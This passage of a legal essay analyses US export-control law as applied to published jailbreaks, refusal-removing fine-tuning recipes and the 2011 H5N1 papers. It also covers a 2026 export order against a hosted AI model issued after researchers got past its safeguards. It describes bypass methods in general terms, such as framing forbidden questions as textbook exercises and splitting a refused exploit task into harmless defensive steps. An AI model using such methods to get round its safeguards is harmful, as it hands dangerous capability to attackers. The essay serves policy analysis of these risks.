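Under § 734.7(b), encryption software classified under entry 5D002 of the Commerce Control List remains subject to the EAR even after publication. Publicly available object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, can fall outside the EAR if the corresponding source code meets criteria set out elsewhere in the regulations.

A 1996 executive order gives the reason. It said the government had to control exports of encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not any "informational value" it might have, and that such software was not to count as "technology". Officials were trying to treat a published program like a physical encryption device, even though it consisted of text.

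The exception therefore depends on both what the program does and the medium in which it is published. Under notes that BIS left unchanged in 2016, a printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is. This distinction has always been slightly awkward, because a reader could type the printed code into a computer. The government loosened its encryption rules after programmers sued, but it kept the principle that published software can remain controlled because of its function.

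### Files that make guns

Paragraph (c) came from a transfer of authority over firearms exports. Until 2020 the State Department controlled exports of most firearms and their plans under the ITAR. The Commerce Department was preparing to take over guns that were not inherently military, and under its ordinary rules anyone could have removed the plans, including files for 3D printers, from export control by posting them. Many commenters objected. Senator Bob Menendez also put a hold on the new rules, and Learn Export Compliance describes the exception as BIS's response to his concerns.

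BIS explained the exception in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). It worried that people anywhere could download the files and make untraceable guns without any government knowing who they were. It conceded that printed guns had no significant military usefulness, but thought unrestricted files would undercut efforts against arms trafficking.

The exception covers only files for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, and the gun must fall under one of four entries on the control list. Someone must post the file on the internet in an electronic format, such as G-code, which gives a machine tool its instructions. The file must also be "ready for insertion" into a printer, machine tool or other equipment that uses it to make the gun or part.

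BIS has interpreted readiness broadly. The 2020 preamble describes a file that the operator can load "without further modification". But BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) also covers design files that a program can convert into machine instructions with "no or minimal" extra information or manipulation by the operator. Without this interpretation, a person could avoid the rule by posting the design and leaving the conversion to the downloader's software. Arms Control Today's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published* (2020) reports that state attorneys general had already argued in court that the rule had loopholes.

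Some commenters thought that any restriction would violate the First Amendment. BIS replied that the files were "functional in nature", since they can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun. It left people free to publish books and magazines about making guns and to discuss the technology. Americans can also give each other the files by hand or by mail within the United States. Gun-file publishers have fought such controls in court, so BIS was partly preparing a legal defence.

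In practice, the licence requirement for posting is close to a ban. BIS presumes that a public post releases the file to every country, including those under embargo, and its policy is to deny applications. Files that were already online remain controlled, however many people have downloaded them. Even if BIS licensed one person to post a file, anyone reposting it would need a separate licence.

### Writing an exception for jailbreaks and recipes

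Both exceptions depend on an entry in the control list, and an exception for jailbreaks would need one too. If BIS only kept published jailbreaks subject to the EAR, they would still be EAR99. BIS would have to list the material, attach a licence requirement to it and then amend § 734.7 so that publication did not end control. It would also have to keep the exception consistent with the entry. The gun exception originally named one firearms entry but now names four, because BIS has created new entries, which *Frequently Asked Questions on Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) describes.

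An exception modelled on paragraph (c) might cover any text or file posted on the internet that is ready to submit to a listed AI model and causes the model to help with a listed dangerous task that its safeguards would otherwise block. A parallel clause for recipes might cover data, settings and code that are ready to use in retraining a listed model so that it stops refusing requests for help with those tasks. The list of tasks would have to be short and specific, because otherwise the exception would cover prompts that only make a chatbot swear.

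At first sight, a jailbreak is even more ready for insertion than a gun file, because a user only has to paste the text into a chat window and send it. Someone printing a gun needs a suitable printer and the right material, and then has to assemble the parts.

Unlike a gun file, which determines what the machine makes, many jailbreaks don't determine what the model writes. A universal jailbreak removes a safeguard, and the user must still add a request, which may be harmless. It is more like a file that switches off a printer's filter against printing receivers than a file for a receiver. The gun exception covers files for making the gun and its main parts but doesn't mention files that disable a printer's filter. A narrow jailbreak with the dangerous request already written into it is a closer match to a gun file.

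A jailbreak may also stop being ready. A gun file should work on suitable machines for years, but a developer can block a prompt soon after seeing it. Even before then, the prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. BIS tells people who are unsure about a gun file to request an official classification. If it did the same for jailbreaks, a prompt might no longer work by the time BIS answered. The exception would need to specify a success rate and a date for measuring it. It would also have to settle whether a blocked prompt stops being controlled, and whether control resumes if someone finds that the prompt works on another model.

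Prose descriptions are a harder problem. BIS could leave gun books unregulated because nobody can feed a chapter on gunsmithing into a machine tool. But a language model accepts ordinary prose, and most jailbreaks are written in it. If a blogger explains that a certain model will answer forbidden questions when the user presents them as textbook exercises, the blogger has described a method and also supplied most of a working prompt.

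If the exception covered only text that works exactly as posted, it would not cover this blogger, even though readers could write the prompt themselves in a minute or paste the explanation into another model and ask it to write one. If BIS instead used the "no or minimal" test from its exception for gun files, the rule would probably cover the blogger, but also many research papers, news reports and warnings to other developers. The gun exception separates ideas from files fairly well because the two look different and a machine can use only the files. With jailbreaks, BIS would have to choose between a rule that is easy to avoid and one that covers discussion of the subject.

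Limiting the exception to electronic posts would not help much either. Retyping a paragraph-long prompt is far less tedious than retyping a long encryption program from a book. A screenshot of a prompt is also nearly as useful as the text, since many models can read images.

Fine-tuning recipes suit this kind of exception better than jailbreak prompts do. A complete package contains a script that a computer runs to alter a copy of the model. A tester can measure the altered model's behaviour, and the developer can't patch it. Someone who has only a description of the method has more work left to do than someone who has only a description of a jailbreak, although a coding model can now do much of that work.

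The recipe clause would have its own gap, however. A printed gun is a physical object, so BIS can control the file and leave the gun to other rules. But a model with its refusals removed is itself a file, and someone could post it instead of the recipe. To close the gap, BIS would need to extend the exception to those models too.

Elicitation prompts would fall outside both clauses because they don't bypass any safeguard. BIS could extend the wording to cover prompts that make a model better at a dangerous task, but general prompting advice often does that too.

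### Why open posting gets the better treatment

Without an exception, § 734.7 treats sharing something with the whole world more leniently than sharing it with a single colleague. If BIS put fine-tuning recipes on the control list with a worldwide licence requirement and left § 734.7 unchanged, a researcher would need a licence to email a recipe to a trusted laboratory in Germany, but if the researcher posted the same recipe on a public website, nobody would need one.

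Restricting who can access files may also make them subject to the EAR. BIS considered a website that gives gun files only to people it has confirmed are American or Canadian. The gun exception would not apply to downloads by those people inside the two countries, but the files would still be subject to the EAR if the limit on access meant they were not published, which it might. A jailbreak database would be in a similar position if it admitted only vetted security researchers and made them promise not to share the contents, but it would count as published if it did no vetting.

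This incentive is weak while the material is EAR99. It would become much stronger if BIS listed jailbreaks or recipes without changing the definition of "published", and the control would mostly affect people who had tried to limit the material's spread.

The exclusion has sensible reasons behind it. BIS cites a long tradition of encouraging the free exchange of ideas, and requiring a licence for one more copy of a public text protects very little. The second reason is weaker when the person who wants the exclusion also made the text public. The State Department's approach to the ITAR removes the incentive to publish a text in order to escape control, because an unapproved post does not end control. But it requires official permission to publish, which is a prior restraint.

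### Applying the rule to Cases A, C and D

In Case A, the person has posted a jailbreak on a public website without limits on sharing it, so it is published and outside the EAR. This seems to hold even if the prompt contains unclassified details of how to make an EAR-controlled toxin, because posting the details publishes them too. The result would be different for missile data covered by the ITAR if the State Department's view is right. Under the EAR, posting the jailbreak on a website that requires a free account probably wouldn't change the result if anyone can open one, but posting it only in an invitation-only chat group would.

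The exclusion does not apply to Case C if the fine-tuning package exists only on the sender's computer, because sending it privately to one person abroad does not make it available to the public. If the sender had downloaded the package from an open repository, it would already be published, and emailing a copy would not export anything subject to the EAR.

The sender in Case C could also post the package first and then send the recipient a link. BIS warns that the EAR forbid transactions intended to evade the rules, but it gave that warning about gun files, which remain controlled after posting. Posting the package would be hard to call evasion, because the regulations expressly allow it. It would still not protect a sender who knew that the recipient was making a biological weapon, because a separate rule bans support for such programmes.

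The result in Case D depends on the company's terms of sale. Prompts sold by subscription count as published if any individual who wants a subscription can buy one. But a company that sells prompts will probably forbid its customers to share them, since otherwise one customer could post the whole set. If that ban goes beyond ordinary copyright, it is probably a restriction on further dissemination, and the prompts remain subject to the EAR. The prompts also remain subject to the EAR if the company keeps them on its own servers and shows customers only the results.

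Suppose the company in Case D allowed resharing and sold to everyone. Its prompts would count as published, and it could sell them to the criminal gang without needing an EAR licence for the prompts themselves. If it then began to check its customers and turn away suspicious ones, the subscription would no longer be open to any individual who wanted it. The prompts would probably be subject to the EAR again, and the company would again have to watch for buyers on restricted lists.

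## The exemption for research and the bird flu papers

The exclusion for published information applies to the preprint in Case B once the researcher posts it. But a project can produce drafts, prompts and test results for months before anything goes online, and foreign students and colleagues often work on them. A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers much of this unpublished material.

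### What the research exclusion requires

Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research from the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. It defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The definition doesn't mention universities or exclude applied work, so research at a company laboratory can qualify, and so can a study that sets out to break one particular chatbot.

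Results count as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them. A sponsor may still review the paper before publication to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied, or to protect patent rights if the delay is temporary. If the researchers accept a broader restriction, they lose the exclusion until the restriction expires or the parties remove it. Results also become subject to the EAR if the researchers decide to keep them restricted or proprietary.

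The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled material given to researchers for their work. If a company gives a university team its non-public method for making a listed toxin, the method stays controlled even if the team publishes everything it finds.

### A preprint, a red-team report and a confidential study

In Case B, nobody else has a say over what the researcher publishes, so the prompts and attack code are outside the EAR from the start. A foreign student can work on them without a licence. This would probably still be true even if BIS added attack code to the control list and wrote an exception to the rule on published information, unless it also amended § 734.8.

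Security researchers often report a flaw to the developer and wait for a fix before they publish, which may make it harder to keep the exclusion. A researcher who promises the developer to wait 90 days is no longer free to publish without restriction, and a delay for safety is not among the reviews that § 734.8 expressly allows. The researcher could reply that the promise was not made for proprietary or national security reasons. It would be a close question, but it would matter only until the 90 days were over. A researcher who waits without promising anything presumably keeps the exclusion throughout.

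If a researcher publishes the method but permanently withholds the most effective prompts, those prompts become subject to the EAR. If BIS listed such prompts, § 734.8 would therefore favour a less cautious researcher who meant to publish everything, much as the exclusion for published information does.

A company's internal red-team report, which records how testers attacked a model and what they got from it, is unlikely to qualify. Bloomfield and colleagues say that confidential test results generally meet neither exclusion. Publishing a summary would not exempt the rest of the report. Even if the model learned only from public sources, the report may not qualify, because the model can combine public facts into something that no single source contains. Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS to create a licence exception for approved organisations that test models for biological risks, with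 conditions such as staff screening and audits.

Whether a study under a confidentiality agreement counts as fundamental research depends on the agreement's wording. When a company pays a professor to test an unreleased model, the findings can still be fundamental research if the company may only remove confidential information that it supplied, but not if it may veto publication because the findings are embarrassing or dangerous. A university could therefore change a project's export status by signing a standard contract.

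Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, calls the American approach peculiar. It exempts an academic who discovers something dangerous and wants to publish all of it, but not a company that keeps a result secret because it is valuable, even though that doesn't make the result a security threat. The criticism seems right, and Charatsis was writing about two actual studies of bird flu.

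### The American response to the bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, although the true proportion is probably lower because mild cases go unrecorded. It rarely spreads between people, and in 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health investigated whether that could change. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory system resembles a human's. Fouchier's group combined genetic engineering with repeated infection of ferrets, and CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that as few as five mutations could be enough for airborne spread.

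Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and in December 2011 unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW) in its report *Improving biosecurity* (2013), this was the first time anyone had advised against full publication of a scientific article for security reasons. Six years earlier, the board had approved publication of two papers on the 1918 flu virus.

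The journals' editors objected that flu researchers needed the details and that no system existed for giving them only to the right people. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication and rejected redaction as unworkable. The NSABB changed its advice in March after reviewing revised manuscripts, by a vote of 12 to 6 in the case of Fouchier's paper.

The board's majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a dangerous strain in the wild. The minority replied that surveillance was too weak to detect such a strain in time, and that the paper could enable misuse in the near future. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that nobody had the data to measure either the benefit or the risk. The board's members had to rely on judgement, and a licensing official would have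 had no better evidence.

The US government did not require an export licence for either paper. Charatsis thinks the reason was probably its broad reading of the research exemption, since both groups meant to publish and had accepted no secrecy terms.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government took a different approach because *Science* is based in the United States. EU Regulation 428/2009, then the main EU law on dual-use exports, required a licence to send listed technology outside the EU, including by email. Its list covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing or producing them. The government concluded that Fouchier's manuscript contained such technology.

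Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, saying in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* that he did not want to create a precedent. He risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he exported without one. On 19 April 2012 the responsible minister, Henk Bleker, told parliament that the government had not banned publication and would weigh health, security and scientific freedom once it had an application. In the same debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012), an opposition member called the licence requirement scientific censorship.

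Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April and received the licence three days later, without conditions. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June. Officials granted the licence quickly, but only after months of argument and an international review of this one paper. Charatsis reports a European Society for Virology estimate that Dutch scientists publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information about listed pathogens. Officials could hardly give all of them the same attention.

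The licence also depended on the paper being published in a journal. The government treated Fouchier as the exporter because an author can withdraw an article before it appears. The government could also name the recipient, an American journal. A researcher who uploads a preprint makes it available in every country at once, so an official could license the upload only by deciding whether the whole world should have the paper.

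### How the Dutch courts read the exemptions

Erasmus Medical Centre went to court over whether Fouchier had needed a licence at all. The EU regulation had two relevant exemptions, which differ from the American ones:

- "Basic scientific research" is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".
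- Information is "in the public domain" if someone has made it available without restrictions on its further dissemination.

The American research exclusion depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, while the EU exemption depends on the purpose of the work. The EU's public domain exemption also has no express equivalent of the American rule for manuscripts intended for publication.

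Fouchier argued that he had studied the basic genetics of how flu spreads through the air, and that his methods had been in the scientific literature for years. The ministry replied that a project can have a general aim while its individual experiments have practical ones, and that known methods can produce new results.

On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland ruled for the government. It held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons. It found that the work was not basic research, because making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves what counted as basic research. It also found that the information was not in the public domain, because the group had made choices that led to new results. The court took the journal's interest in the paper as further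 evidence that the information was new.

This reasoning makes the public domain exemption nearly useless for an original paper. Journals publish papers because they contain something new, and under the ruling the new material is not in the public domain until it has been published, which requires a licence. The court accepted that licensing could delay research but gave more weight to preventing the spread of weapons.

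The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in June 2015 without deciding whether the district court had read the exemptions correctly. Fouchier had already received his licence and published in full, so winning could not improve his position. The court would not rule just to guide future cases, and it said the district court should not have heard the dispute. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government still considered its approach vindicated, but the annulled ruling has no force as a precedent. A scientist who wanted a court to interpret the exemptions would probably have to be refused a licence, or go to court without applying for one.

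The EU has since replaced the 2009 regulation, but its *EU list of dual use items* (2025) still exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Member states have not all read these exemptions as the Dutch court did. Charatsis says Germany and the United Kingdom, then a member, distinguished proprietary research from publicly available research, which is closer to the American approach. According to Héau's *The EU Research Security Initiative* (2025), the EU's governments recommended in 2024 that the European Commission provide guidance on rules for transferring know-how.

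If the EU listed fine-tuning recipes, the Dutch court's reading would catch many papers on AI security. Making a model stop refusing is a practical goal, like making a virus airborne. A researcher who studied why training produces refusals would have a better claim to be doing basic research, but many papers both explain a weakness and demonstrate an attack on it. The Dutch academy considered the boundary between basic and applied research fluid and thought security assessments should cover both where there was good reason to assess the risks. This seems more sensible than having a licensing officer decide what a researcher was mainly trying to do.

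### A virus method and a fine-tuning recipe

Fouchier's paper and a fine-tuning recipe both tell a reader how to make something more dangerous, but Fouchier's paper leaves the reader with much more work. Someone who wanted his virus would need a suitable strain of H5N1, skill in genetic engineering and a way to test the result. Fouchier's experiments used ferrets and a high-containment laboratory. Written methods also leave out much of what matters. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that the success of weapons programmes depends on factors such as management and organisation, which people cannot easily transfer.

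Fouchier argued that terrorists had much easier options than his virus and that the methods were already public. Enemark partly disagrees, because gathering scattered information into one clear account reduces the time and skill a reader needs. The same is true of a recipe that combines known fine-tuning methods. But a complete recipe helps the user more than a clear account does, because a computer carries out most of the steps. The user needs the open-weight model, a modest amount of computing power and some ability to fix software errors.

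The method and the recipe also produce different things. Fouchier's method produces a virus that might itself start a pandemic, although nobody knew how dangerous it would be to people, and none of the ferrets infected through the air died. A recipe produces a model that refuses fewer requests. Someone who wants a biological weapon would still need a laboratory and most of the skills that a reader of Fouchier's paper would need, but someone who wants to attack a computer network may get code from the model that they can use immediately.

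The flu paper was dangerous partly because well-meaning laboratories might repeat the experiment and let the virus escape. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, whom Enemark cites, put the chance of at least one accidental infection at nearly 20 percent over ten years. Repeating a fine-tuning run produces a file, which is harmless until someone misuses it. This weakens the case for keeping recipes from other researchers.

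Enemark proposes a compromise between censorship and full publication. A government could license a scientist to send the complete findings to named recipients, so that flu experts would get the details without making them public. This might work well for a jailbreak of a closed model, because the developer is an obvious recipient and can block the prompt before anyone else learns of it. It would be less useful for a recipe aimed at an open-weight model, which the developer cannot patch.

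Nobody can recall Fouchier's bird flu paper or a fine-tuning recipe once it has spread. But after the paper appeared, governments could still restrict access to virus samples, watch for the mutations and test vaccines against them. Enemark adds that a pandemic eventually ends and that health services can reduce its effects. After a recipe spreads, the model's developer can try to make its next model harder to retrain, but people can keep using the old one.

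## The export order that followed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use the model. It did so after the government learned that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, but it did not require a licence for sharing their method. The US government acted much faster than the Dutch government, which had argued for months over whether one scientific paper could go abroad without a licence.

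### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

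Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A customer later alleged in a court complaint, reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

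The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained subject to the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

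By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, and it is unclear whether the government made any of them a condition of lifting the order.

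### The dispute over what the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic refused. He said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and that the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

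Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry can fail in some narrow way.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then asked for ordinary defensive work on the same code and, through several manual steps,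 turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check that the repair works.

Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce that demonstration too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller and older models. If these results are right, a foreign attacker could have obtained everything in the Amazon report without Fable 5, including from Kimi K2.7, whose developer is outside American jurisdiction.

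Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but others reached it too. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories also thought other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Their view is weaker evidence than Moussouris's account, because she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

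The tests compared models on the flaws in the report, which were fairly simple, so they don't show what a skilled attacker could have done with the same approach on harder targets. That may have been what worried officials, but the government has published no evidence that the approach worked on such targets. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, carries out such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the talk of a cyber weapon looks exaggerated.

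Moussouris was probably wrong to write that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, since within three weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked it almost every time. But she also warned that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The powers that Lutnick cited

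Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something that didn't need one before. BIS can send these letters without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. It has sent them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters typically concern particular customers and often precede a public rule, but Lutnick's covered every foreign person in the world, which was new.

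The procedure is also simpler than an ordinary licence application, which officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter received no such review and did not need one.

Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve those agencies' purposes. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported hacking abilities give this concern some basis, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against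 every foreign person regardless of country. The government could reply that an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, which would be a reason to check accounts more carefully but doesn't easily explain a licence requirement for Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It isn't tied to a list of countries, so it suits a worldwide requirement better. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have gone on to publish a temporary entry on the control list, stating which technical characteristics make a model a concern. Other developers would then have known whether their models were covered.

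Both provisions assume that somebody exports a controlled item. Mayer Brown considers the government's position new on both the item and the export. The January 2025 rule covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter covered "models", and he did not identify any other item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce could have relied on the old entry for weights, because it dates the rescission to May 2025. The entry was in fact still in the regulations in June 2026, but it would have helped little because the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

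### Whether a prompt and a reply export the model

A Fable 5 user sends a prompt to a server, where the model processes it, and gets back an answer. The user never receives the weights, the source code or a description of the model's design. To treat this as an export, the government must show that Anthropic either sent the model out of the country or "released" the model's technology to a foreign person.

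The first is difficult because the model stays where it is. The second depends on the rule for deemed exports. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal something about the technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that answering a prompt releases the model.

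BIS has also long held that remote use of hosted software is not an export. This view rests on advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on widely and which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Under these opinions, a French company that pays to run calculations on an American program is buying a service, and one that asks Fable 5 to review a contract seems to be doing the same.

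The government's most likely argument is that access to a model amounts to release if enough of its answers can reproduce much of the model. This could happen through distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities in this way.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes slowly reconstruct something like a program's human-readable source code from its object code, yet the deemed export rule covers source code and leaves out object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. The comparison is inexact because distilling a model may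 be more practical than reverse engineering a large program. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on users who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, but it would not explain why a single prompt from a foreign student is an export.

The government has a stronger case with Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since they see the technology itself. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thinks export control applies most clearly to weights. He also points out that barring these employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

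Another argument, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that an answer that helps a foreign user carry out a cyberattack might itself be technology. The Law Reform Institute applied the same idea to weapons data. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick did not mention answers in his letter or say which controlled items they might help someone build. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so the government would have to defend a ban on all of them as a precaution.

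The jailbreak matters to this argument because the precaution has some basis if a simple change of wording defeats the filters, and is unnecessary if they reliably block controlled answers. But the answers in the Amazon report were poor evidence, because some concerned publicly known flaws in open-source code, and the EAR does not cover information that is already public.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have invoked § 734.7, the exclusion for published information, because so many people had access to the model. This seems wrong, because even a model that hundreds of millions of people can use may be unpublished, and none of Fable 5's users could copy it or pass it on.

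### The remote access bill and the Legion lawsuit

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed he had. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, as well as exports of them, and punish violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes the target as Chinese companies that rent American chips in overseas data centres. The House passed the bill in January 2026. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) still described it in mid-November only as having passed the House.

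Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since the House would be unlikely to grant a power that already existed. The bill is some evidence for that view, but lawmakers sometimes legislate to remove doubt, and a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. BIS has also been moving towards controls on access without the bill. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* mentions 2025 guidance that giving Chinese users access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence under the catch-all rules. In November 2026 BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips and servers, which took effect immediately.

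Even if the bill became law, it would not cover jailbreaks. It concerns access to a controlled item, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot normally already has an account. The jailbreak changes which answers the person gets, and sharing the prompt does not give anyone access to a server.

A court might have settled some of these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials",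 which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case seems to have been published by early December. The case may end as Fouchier's did in Amsterdam, where the judges declined to decide a dispute that no longer affected him. Legion could object that the Commerce Department can send another letter at any time. Until a court rules, other companies have to guess whether access to a hosted model is an export, and a company facing a 90-minute deadline will probably comply before it challenges the order.

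### Licensing without a published rule

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes the order's clause that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

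Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a licensing system has developed anyway. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the Anthropic order as the implicit threat that makes such requests hard to refuse. Kessler came close to confirming this in July when, according to S&P Global, he told a congressman that BIS could restrict the models of developers who stayed outside the voluntary system, and that developers now understood this.

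Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments.

The June clause provides only that one section of the executive order creates no licensing power, and Lutnick relied on export law, which the order did not repeal. The government's later conduct therefore contradicts the clause less starkly than Conner claims. Conner is more persuasive about secrecy, because neither a developer nor a court can check a decision against a standard that nobody outside the process has seen. Several members of Congress from both parties raised related concerns at Kessler's hearing. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to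 restrict a model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary use.

### Why the government controlled the model

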